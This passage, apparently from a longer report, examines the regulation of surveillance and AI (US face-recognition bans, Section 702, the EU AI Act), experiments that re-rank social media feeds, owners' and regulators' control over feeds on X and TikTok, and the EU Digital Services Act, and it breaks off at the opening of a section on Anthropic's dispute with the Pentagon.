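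The claim that design matters more than institutions is harder to support, even with the paper's own cases. Only one of the six governments, Amsterdam's, is confirmed to have dismantled its system, and it was in a democracy. The city had tested SlimmeCheck, software for detecting welfare fraud, and found that it wrongly flagged applicants from non-Western backgrounds more often and performed worse than the existing method. The only two systems known to have had independent evaluations, SlimmeCheck and the British cameras, were also in democracies. Police in Moscow used face recognition to detain people for protesting, while in London a man whom the cameras misidentified was able to take the head of the police to court, though he lost.

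The six cases cannot show how much each factor matters, especially since Sania and colleagues set aside features that might restrain abuse. A system's design seems to limit what a government could do with it, and institutions affect what the government actually does. An election can change the government much faster than engineers can separate databases, so a system that is fairly harmless under one government may not be under the next.

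### City bans and federal powers in the United States

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition, and more than a dozen others followed. City councils oversee these bans, and in some cities residents can sue. Several governments loosened their restrictions as worries about crime grew. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 but allowed police to use it in violent crime cases in 2022. Virginia largely stopped its local police from using it in 2021 and relaxed the rule a year later.

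Minneapolis banned its police from using face recognition in 2021. The ban applied only to city employees, so it did not stop federal agents from scanning people's faces there in 2026.

Congress could restrict those agents, but US surveillance law has large gaps even where it is most detailed. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each person. A special court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets. The government may not target Americans or anyone inside the country, but agencies still collect whatever Americans write to the targets, and the FBI can later search the stored messages for an American's name without a warrant.

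The government says that Section 702 is one of its best sources on terrorism and cyberattacks, and that requiring a warrant would slow urgent searches. In April 2024 a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212 to 212 vote, and Congress renewed Section 702 for two years. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that warrantless searches under Section 702 had violated the Constitution, but other judges do not have to follow her decision. The expiry date is also a limited check, because the surveillance court's yearly approvals can outlast the law.

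### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV, or predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of his personality. The article also bans the police from using real-time face recognition in public places, except to:

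- search for particular victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- find suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years

A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. They can use the exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing them.

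Most of London's deployments would probably be illegal under these rules, because the police look for thousands of people at once and make some arrests for offences such as breaching a court order. The convicted paedophile in Chiswick's example might not have been stopped unless the police already had a reason to look for him. This is a drawback of the European approach, though a judge could still approve a search for a dangerous person.

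National regulators enforce the bans. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether they can fine public bodies. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the Act's safeguards vague at best and easy to get around at worst, and advises Britain not to copy them. But the twelve British rights groups want rules closer to Europe's.

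The ban on real-time use does not cover retrospective searches. The Act classes these as high-risk and requires the police to get approval for many of them. The EU's Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027 but left the ban on real-time use in force. Until the postponed duties apply, police can search footage of a crowd the day after it was recorded, subject mainly to data-protection and national law.

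### The national-security exemption

The AI Act also does not apply to systems used only for national security. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, made a similar exemption in its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must ensure that public bodies use AI in keeping with human rights and democracy, and must give people a way to complain. The convention does not ban any particular use, but governments must consider whether some need a ban. They set up their own oversight and report to a conference of the other members, which cannot fine them.

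Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, as long as they respect international human-rights law. The agencies with the most secret databases are therefore the least likely to have to explain their actions under it. Each government also decides, at least at first, what counts as national security. China is not a party to the convention, but its government defended the detentions in Xinjiang on similar national-security grounds.

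## Experiments on feeds run without the platforms, 2023–2026

The 2020 election experiments depended on Meta, which altered the feeds for the researchers while also changing them for its own reasons. From 2023, other researchers studied feeds without a company's consent. They paid volunteers and recorded or changed the feeds in the volunteers' browsers.

### Changing a feed from the browser

A browser extension is a small program that people add to a browser such as Chrome, often to block ads. It can read and change a web page before the user sees it. When a volunteer opens Facebook or X (Twitter until July 2023), the site sends the browser posts that the platform has already ranked. The extension sends these posts to the researchers' server, which reorders them and returns them for display.

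Stray and colleagues used this method in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested five alternative rankings. Their server could also delete posts or add new ones, but it left advertisements and posts without text in place. Sending posts through the server slowed the sites by a second or two. People might use a slower site less, so the control group's posts also went through the server, which returned them unchanged.

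Language models have made the method much more useful because they can detect whether a post insults the other party, and do so in about the time a page takes to load. A simple program can handle only tasks such as sorting posts by date or author.

A browser extension does not work in the phone apps where people do most of their scrolling. Researchers also see only the posts the platform sends, not the much larger pool it chose from. As in the 2020 experiments, everyone outside the study keeps the ordinary feed, so politicians and publishers have no reason to write differently.

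### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, used an extension only to collect posts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and recorded the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed. At the same time, they retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

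The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more partisan hostility (by 0.24) than the newest ones. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them (by 0.17). They also rated the ranked political tweets as less worth seeing than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Using a language model's ratings of the tweets instead of the readers' gave similar results.

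This is good evidence that ranking for engagement shows people angrier posts than they would see from only the accounts they follow. It is weaker evidence about polarisation, because someone who has just read an insult may report disliking the other party but feel the same as usual a few hours later.

Milli and colleagues also point out a problem with using a chronological feed as the comparison. People find many of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed, so the ranking gradually shapes the chronological feed too.

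### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Later that year, Germain Gauthier of Bocconi University and three colleagues paid nearly 5,000 active American users of X to keep to one of the site's two feeds for about seven weeks. The "For You" feed ranks posts and adds some from accounts the user does not follow, while "Following" shows the newest posts from followed accounts. Participants changed feeds with X's own setting, and an extension recorded what they saw. *Nature* published the results in February 2026.

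Costa reports in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* that participants who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved to the right on several questions. They became more likely to prioritize inflation, immigration and crime, to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and to take a pro-Kremlin view of the war in Ukraine. The shifts were about 0.1 standard deviations. Participants did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans or come to dislike the other party more.

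People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept much the same political views, so turning the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect of turning it on. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) attributes this to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed promoted right-wing activists and demoted traditional news outlets, and users began following the activists whose posts they saw. They continued to see those activists' posts after switching to the chronological feed because they now followed them.

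The explanation is plausible, but the two comparisons involve different kinds of people. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that people who had turned the ranking off before the experiment may respond to it differently from people who had always left it on. In the same collection of comments, the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the ranking promoted whatever drew engagement, which on X in 2023 happened to be conservative content. On another site or in another country, the ranking might favor the other side.

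If the explanation is right, a ranking's effects will persist after it is switched off, because users will still follow the accounts they found under it. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) adds that experiments which only switched a ranking off, as Meta's did, could not show whether it had already shaped people's views. This criticism is fair, but it explains less well why those experiments found no effect on affective polarisation, since switching X's ranking on did not change that either.

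### Moving hostile posts up and down

A ranked feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, so it is hard to tell which one matters. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed users' exposure to only one kind of post on X. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2025.

A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes that may threaten democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. These posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

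The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. They took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. After three days with ordinary feeds, the researchers moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week, which cut the number they saw by 91%. For others, the researchers added hostile posts, which raised the number they saw by 23%. They took the extra posts from other participants' feeds because they didn't have access to all of X's posts. Each group had its own control group.

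People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did, while people who saw more hostile posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder. While scrolling, the first group reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale and the second about 5 points more, but their reported emotions showed no significant difference the day after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

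Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of growth in American polarisation. The comparison makes 2 degrees sound large partly because the dislike has grown slowly. Given the margin of error, the effect in each group could be anywhere from about 0.2 degrees to more than 4. This imprecision may explain why a 23% increase in hostile posts appeared to matter as much as a 91% cut. The last survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

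The changes had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reshared posts. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts drew more than non-political ones. Ranking by engagement may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political posts.

### Bridging-based ranking

A platform that pushes hostile posts down has to decide what to show instead, and one option is to ask its users. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-ranking each participant's roughly twenty tweets according to which ones the participant wanted to see. The new feed was less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

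Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different political sides like. X uses the idea in Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to other people's posts.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans see two posts. An attack on a Republican senator gets 300 likes from Democrats and 10 from Republicans. A post about volunteers helping after a flood gets 100 and 90. Counting likes puts the attack first, by 310 to 190. A simple bridging score takes the lower of the two sides' approval:

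bridging score = min(share of Democrats who like it, share of Republicans who like it)

The attack scores 1% and the flood post 9%, so the flood post now ranks first.

The drawback of bridging is that either side can push a post down the feed by disliking it. If the senator really had taken bribes, his supporters' dislikes could keep an accurate report of it near the bottom of everyone's feed. Bridging might make citizens friendlier to one another while making a ruler's misconduct harder to notice.

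### Five rankings for six months

Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking designs, picked three and added two of their own. They randomly assigned each volunteer to one of the five designs or to the ordinary feed. The extension altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X together from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers the 9,386 people who kept the extension installed for at least a week.

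The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk for those significant at the 5% level. The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The experience index includes whether people had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experience |
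|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties' voters | −0.011 | −0.010 |
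| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of differing politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Across the five rankings, the index of affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Roughly half of that fall came from people feeling less warm towards their own party. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, a change that on its own just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 degrees cover only the change in warmth towards the other party.

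Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. Even people with extra news in their feeds got no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Participants also reported more negative experiences, mostly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both rankings added posts from accounts that participants did not follow, and news is often depressing. Moving toxic posts down and bridging posts up reduced polarisation without a significant increase in negative experiences.

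Diverse Approval came closest to the bridging rule in the example above, and it did the least to reduce polarisation. It used a language model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, and required a score of at least 3 for both. The researchers had not systematically checked these estimates, so the weak result may be due to inaccurate scores rather than to bridging itself.

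Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They conclude that a healthier feed need not hurt a platform's business. The figure for X may be too high. They give the same figure in their appendix for the two Uprank rankings alone, and the five separate estimates average only about 0.13 minutes.

Luck could also account for some of the findings. Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If the rankings changed none of them, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed the 5% significance test (1 − 0.95¹⁰). All five rankings appeared to reduce polarisation, but the researchers compared them all with the same control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

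### A degree and a half

Someone who had rated her own party 70 and the other 30 would now rate them about 69 and 31. The average gap would also fall by 1.5 degrees if one person in twenty narrowed the gap by 30 degrees and the other nineteen did not change. Ratings vary so much from person to person that a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen person with an ordinary feed only about 51% of the time.

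Participants also had little exposure to the altered rankings. They spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in their browsers, and the extension could not change what they saw on their phones. The final survey came after three to four months of altered feeds, not six. The estimate also includes answers from just before the election, when three of the rankings had been running on Facebook for at most about two weeks.

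Other ways of reducing partisan dislike have larger effects, averaging 5.4 degrees in a review that Stray and colleagues cite. But most are one-off exercises, and according to the review, it is doubtful that their effects would last or that anyone could offer them to enough people. A company could apply a new ranking to all its users at once and leave it running.

### Why the 2020 experiments found less

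The results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and the 2020 experiments are closer than they seem. The 2020 estimates of the effect on affective polarisation were all smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, and the new estimate is 0.027, though only Stray and colleagues could distinguish their effect from zero, and only barely. But Nyhan and colleagues' 2020 experiment was precise enough to detect an effect as large as that of the best new rankings, so moving like-minded posts down the feed probably has a smaller effect than those rankings.

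The type of change researchers made to the feed probably matters more than how long it lasted. The 2020 experiments reordered posts by date or source, which affected tone only indirectly. Moving like-minded posts down the feed cut uncivil content by only about a tenth, whereas Piccardi and colleagues cut hostile posts by about nine-tenths. The two teams defined hostility differently, but the second change was much larger. It could also affect more of the feed, because about a third of the posts participants saw on X were political, a far larger share than on Facebook in 2020.

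The same reasoning may explain why switching on X's ranking did not make people dislike the other party more, even though Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking had favoured hostile tweets a few months earlier. A chronological feed on X also contains plenty of hostility, so the difference between the two feeds may have been too small to have an effect.

None of these experiments could test what would happen if a company changed everyone's feed. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarisation in that case, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, because political parties told Facebook they had turned negative to suit its 2018 formula. But politicians might also discover that the easiest way to please both sides is to attack somebody neither side likes. In 2017, for example, a post against the Rohingya might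 have won approval from Myanmar's main political camps and so earned a high bridging score. The ranking that moved toxic posts down offers some protection, because it penalised scapegoating.

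## Owners, regulators and the control of feeds, 2022–2026

The researchers who changed people's feeds from the browser needed volunteers. A platform's owner can change everyone's feed without asking.

Suppose a platform shows each of its 50 million users 200 posts a day, and two of them usually support a certain candidate. If engineers adjust the ranking so that each user sees three, the candidate gains 50 million views a day, while 99.5% of every feed stays the same. A single user could not tell this from normal daily variation. Researchers who recorded the feeds of 1,000 volunteers would see an increase from about 2,000 such posts a day to 3,000, but only if they had started recording before the change. They would also have to rule out a rise in the candidate's popularity as the cause.

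Any owner of a large feed can make it show users more of certain posts. That doesn't prove that an owner has done so on purpose, or that the extra posts changed anyone's mind. In the best-known disputes, over X, TikTok and an annulled election in Romania, the evidence that somebody could influence the feed is much stronger than the evidence that this influence changed how people voted.

### X under Elon Musk

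Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, took it off the stock market and became its sole director. In April 2023 he said he had cut the staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. This left him with no independent board and far fewer employees who might refuse an instruction, although some employees evidently still spoke to reporters. Twitter, now called X, has since become part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

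The best evidence that Twitter boosted its owner's tweets comes from 13 to 16 February 2023. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, compared views of tweets by Musk and President Biden on those days with views in the first week of the month. Views of Musk's tweets rose to about four standard deviations above their earlier average, while Biden's showed no such rise. People who saw Musk's tweets were no more likely than before to like or reply to them, which suggests that the tweets had not become more interesting.

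Press reports said engineers had raised Musk's ranking by hand after one of Biden's tweets about the Super Bowl drew more views than Musk's own. Musk called the reports false. On 12 February he had said that a fault was stopping most of his tweets from reaching his followers, and fixing that fault might explain the jump in his views. But a repair should have had a lasting effect, and the jump ended within four days.

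The extra views seem to have had some influence beyond Twitter. Words from Musk's tweets spread further into Facebook and Instagram posts about him than they had the week before, though not significantly further on Reddit. Some of this spread was probably discussion of the boost itself. The boost also annoyed people, and use of the hashtag #BlockElon rose more than tenfold.

Milli and colleagues collected their data in the same month and found that Twitter's ranking amplified Musk's account far more than any other. They counted how many more of his tweets appeared in ranked feeds than in chronological ones, without adjusting for his popularity, so some of the gap would probably have existed even if someone else had owned Twitter. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found that accounts Musk had interacted with reached, on average, 1.5 more of the study's 376 users through the ranked feed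 than similar accounts did. A reply from Musk draws attention to an account, and the ranking favours accounts that get attention, so this difference could have arisen without anyone giving those accounts special weight.

Evidence about politics on X is harder to interpret. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that after Musk bought Twitter, engagement rose more for accounts it classed as contentious than for users in general. It could not separate the effect of the ranking from other causes, such as those accounts' supporters becoming more active.

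Graham and Andrejevic, two researchers in Australia, later looked for changes in engagement on X around the 2024 presidential election. According to the abstract in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, engagement jumped for all the accounts they examined in mid-July, around the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest* reports that Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones. But Musk's endorsement came shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump, and an assassination attempt would increase interest in Republican accounts even if X had not changed its ranking.

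The experiment in which X's ranked feed moved users to the right on several questions is better evidence that the feed affects opinion, but the ranking could have had this effect just by promoting whatever drew engagement. The company probably boosted Musk's tweets for a few days in 2023, but nobody has shown that he had it favour a party or that the feed changed an election result.

### Reading the published code

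X published much of its ranking code in 2023 and a large update in 2025. It said the release would let outsiders work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested this claim by starting from the finished feed and tracing each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code.

Researchers found 13 places where X's published code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For example, the code by default reduces the scores of posts from accounts a user does not follow to 75% of their original value, but X can change that percentage. The 2025 version also uses Grok, a general-purpose language model, to label posts and help moderate and rank them. X has not released Grok's instructions or weights.

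A boost for one account could therefore be in an unpublished setting, where nobody reading the code would find it. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. The release shows fairly well what kind of system X uses, but not how its owner has configured it.

### TikTok's American owners

In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of the American business. Supporters feared that China's government could obtain Americans' data or covertly change what they saw. The US government admitted in court that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the concern about Americans' data.

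A joint venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each got 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The new company is responsible for retraining the recommendation software on American users' data. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, says in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, that the American version is "almost a complete fork", meaning a separate product split from the original.

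Within days of the sale, some users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of Trump and of immigration agents. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor announced an investigation. The suspicion was understandable, because Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump, whose administration brokered the deal. But like the earlier suspicion of ByteDance, it rested on an owner's ability and possible motive to interfere, which do not show that interference took place. The sale reduced China's influence over what Americans see, but whoever controls the feed still has as much influence as before.

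### Romania's annulled vote

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had praised Vladimir Putin, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him below 10%, and he had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

Romania's president had just declassified intelligence reports about the campaign on TikTok. They described about 25,000 accounts that had become very active in the last two weeks, and one user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. According to the reports, TikTok had also not labelled his videos as campaign material. The reports mainly suggested that outsiders had made Georgescu look popular so that TikTok's existing ranking would show him to more people, rather than that TikTok's owner had changed the ranking's weights.

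It is less clear who was behind the campaign. The reports pointed to a foreign state, which many people took to mean Russia, but the government did not publish proof. Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

Nobody has established how many votes the videos won for Georgescu. He beat the third-placed candidate by about 350,000 votes, so the videos would have had to bring him about one in six of his 2.1 million voters to put him in the run-off. That is possible, but many Romanians already wanted a candidate like him. When the country voted again in May 2025, after the authorities had barred Georgescu, another far-right candidate won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off.

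The annulment was itself a large use of power. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election based solely on classified intelligence, because voters and candidates cannot check it. If a feed's influence is hard to prove or disprove, a government could exploit that uncertainty to cancel a vote it had lost.

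### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, responded to the Romanian vote by investigating whether TikTok had done enough about risks to elections. It did so under the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest rules cover platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms have to:

- assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to elections, public debate, health and children
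- take reasonable and effective measures to reduce those risks, if necessary by changing how they rank posts
- explain the main factors in their ranking in plain language
- offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling, such as one in chronological order
- give approved researchers the non-public data they need to study the risks

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker reports that ByteDance hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would allow a fine of about $11 billion.

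The law does not ban ranking by engagement or define how much risk is too much. The company judges the risk first, and the Commission decides whether that judgement was good enough.

### The fine on X

The first fine was much smaller and did not directly concern ranking. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*; European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X had sold blue ticks that misled users about whose accounts it had verified, kept an inadequate public record of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data. Obstructing researchers still matters for ranking, because without data from X they would struggle to detect a boost like the one in the example.

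X has complied with the decision and challenged it. Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports that X appealed in February 2026, and that in July the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches, with an independent audit. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) says that in September the American government asked the EU's General Court to let it intervene on X's side. The American government accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to protect its citizens by law.

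How X ranks posts may still become a case under the EU's Digital Services Act. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok and extended an older one to cover X's recommender system.

### Addictive design

In February 2026 the European Commission made its first finding against the design of a social media platform. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticised the app's endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and highly personalised ranking. The Commission concluded that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss the app's reminders to take a break. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

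The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. It suggested that Meta switch off endless scrolling and automatic play by default and make its ranking "less engagement-oriented", according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). That phrase does not specify how large the change must be, so Meta could reduce the weight on comments by a tenth and claim to have complied.

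### TikTok's For You feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission was more specific. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*) that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking. They had analysed about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. They thought each video might be harmless alone, but hundreds in a row could damage a vulnerable person's mental health.

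TikTok has a "not interested" button, but Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that, in the Commission's view, the software gives more weight to how long people watch. Suppose a feed gives a video one point for each second it expects a user to watch, and subtracts 10 points if the user has rejected similar videos. A weight-loss video with 40 expected seconds would score 30, and would still rank above a cookery video with 25. (TikTok's actual formula is secret.)

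The Commission therefore suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, make its controls easier to find and test its software regularly. The first two changes would reverse YouTube's 2012 move to watch time. They would probably help people who keep watching things they wish they could avoid. They might do less for someone with an eating disorder who searches for weight-loss videos and follows the people who make them, because searching and following are explicit choices too.

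TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how the platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok also said users already had direct control over what they saw. Outsiders cannot yet settle the dispute because the Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from preparing for them.

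TikTok itself may hold some of the best evidence. According to an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, TikTok kept about 10% of its users as a control group, without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The control group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. Comparing this group with other users could show how well the changes worked. The case also shows how routinely a company can experiment on people without their knowledge.

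None of the findings against TikTok and Meta is final, and both companies can contest the evidence. Regulators fined X about seventeen months after issuing preliminary findings against it. At that pace, a decision on the For You feed would come in about April 2028, and an appeal could add years.

### Lawsuits in the United States

American plaintiffs have mostly sued platforms for harming children, rather than for favouring a politician. In September 2026 TikTok avoided a trial by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). TikTok and ByteDance also agreed to pay $400 million to settle a federal children's privacy case, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. In July, Verfassungsblog's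 *Press-Release Governance* (2026) noted that American courts had recently found Meta liable for addictive design.

These cases can make a design expensive without limiting who controls it. European officials told Martin that the Alabama settlement "does not go as deep" into the ranking as their own case. TikTok can keep all the restrictions it promised for teenagers and still show adults more posts about a politician its owners like.

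### Which remedies limit an owner

Most remedies governments have tried so far protect users' health, and only some would stop an owner from promoting his own views.

| Remedy | What changes | Effect on an owner's power | Effect on users' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design duties | The signals and features a company may use | Small, because the owner still sets the other weights | Direct, if the new design works |
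| User-chosen ranking | Who orders the posts | Large, if many people choose another ranking | Depends on what they choose |
| Age limits | Who may use the platform | Almost none, because adults keep the same feed | Possibly large for children who obey them |
| Ownership rules | Who sets the weights | Moves the power to somebody else | None directly |

A ban on using viewing time to rank posts would not have prevented the boost that Musk's tweets seem to have received in 2023, since engineers could multiply his score whatever signals went into it. Age limits would not have prevented it either, because they do not change the feeds that voters see. Australia has barred under-16s from social media since December 2025, and the EU plans to keep out children under 13 and allow only limited, supervised use until 15.

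Letting users choose how their feeds are ranked would limit owners most directly. Under the DSA, large platforms only have to offer one feed without profiling, and they still design it themselves. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to keep users' choice of such a feed, because its apps kept switching users back. A more ambitious version, often called middleware, would let independent organisations rank posts. Bluesky, a smaller social network, already lets users choose feeds that other people have built.

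If ten independent organisations each ranked a tenth of users' feeds, none of them could change what more than a tenth of users saw. But most people keep the default setting, and if only 5% chose another feed, the platform's owner would still control the feeds of the other 95%. The owner could also delete a post or ban its author, and no outside ranking can show people a deleted post. Choice might also make rabbit holes worse if people picked feeds that showed them only what they already liked.

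Ownership rules could do more than the American TikTok law did. A government could require a board with the right to block ranking changes, or forbid one person to control several large platforms. Either rule would bring back some of the people who can refuse a change to the feed. The TikTok law only excluded an owner from a rival country. That is a reasonable aim for national security, but it offers little protection from an owner friendly with the American government.

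### A regulator's power over speech

Limiting an owner can also give power to the regulator. In the November case, the Commission is trying to change how often people see lawful videos. The Commission investigates platforms, decides whether they broke the rules and sets the fines, although courts can overturn its decisions.

Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog that the Commission gains much of its influence before any court rules. The DSA does not define addictive design or require platforms to switch off endless scrolling, so companies cannot easily know in advance what they must do to comply. A company facing years of uncertainty and a possible fine of 6% of turnover may accept changes that a judge would never have ordered. Morgan considers the harm real, but wants the Commission to consult the public, publish guidelines and then enforce them.

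American officials go further and call the law censorship. In a report, the House Judiciary Committee accused the Commission of having "pressured" platforms to change their moderation rules worldwide, according to Computer Weekly. The fine on X is a poor example of censorship, since X could fix every breach without removing an opinion. The US Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms' choices about which posts to show can be protected speech, but left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. An American law that copied the Commission's demands would probably be challenged in court over that question.

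How much power a regulator gains depends on the kind of order it gives. An order to stop ranking videos by viewing time applies to every video, whether it is about diets or the government. An order to show fewer videos about sadness requires someone to decide which videos are sad, though the potential for political abuse is fairly small. The DSA also covers risks to "civic discourse", and reducing those could require someone to decide which political posts are harmful. The potential for abuse is greater there, because a government could use this power to hide its critics.

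The proposed KIDS Act, which Martin describes, takes the more general approach of forbidding platforms to rely only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A rule that gave every adult a lasting choice of ranking would also be politically neutral. Regulators under this government or the next could enforce it without reading any posts.

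## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2025–2026

Anthropic, an American company, tried to limit what its own government did with AI. Its model, Claude, is a general-purpose system, but the company's dispute with the Pentagon was over two particular uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. If software replaced the soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order, the company that supplied the software might still refuse to let it be used that way.

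### A contract with two exclusions

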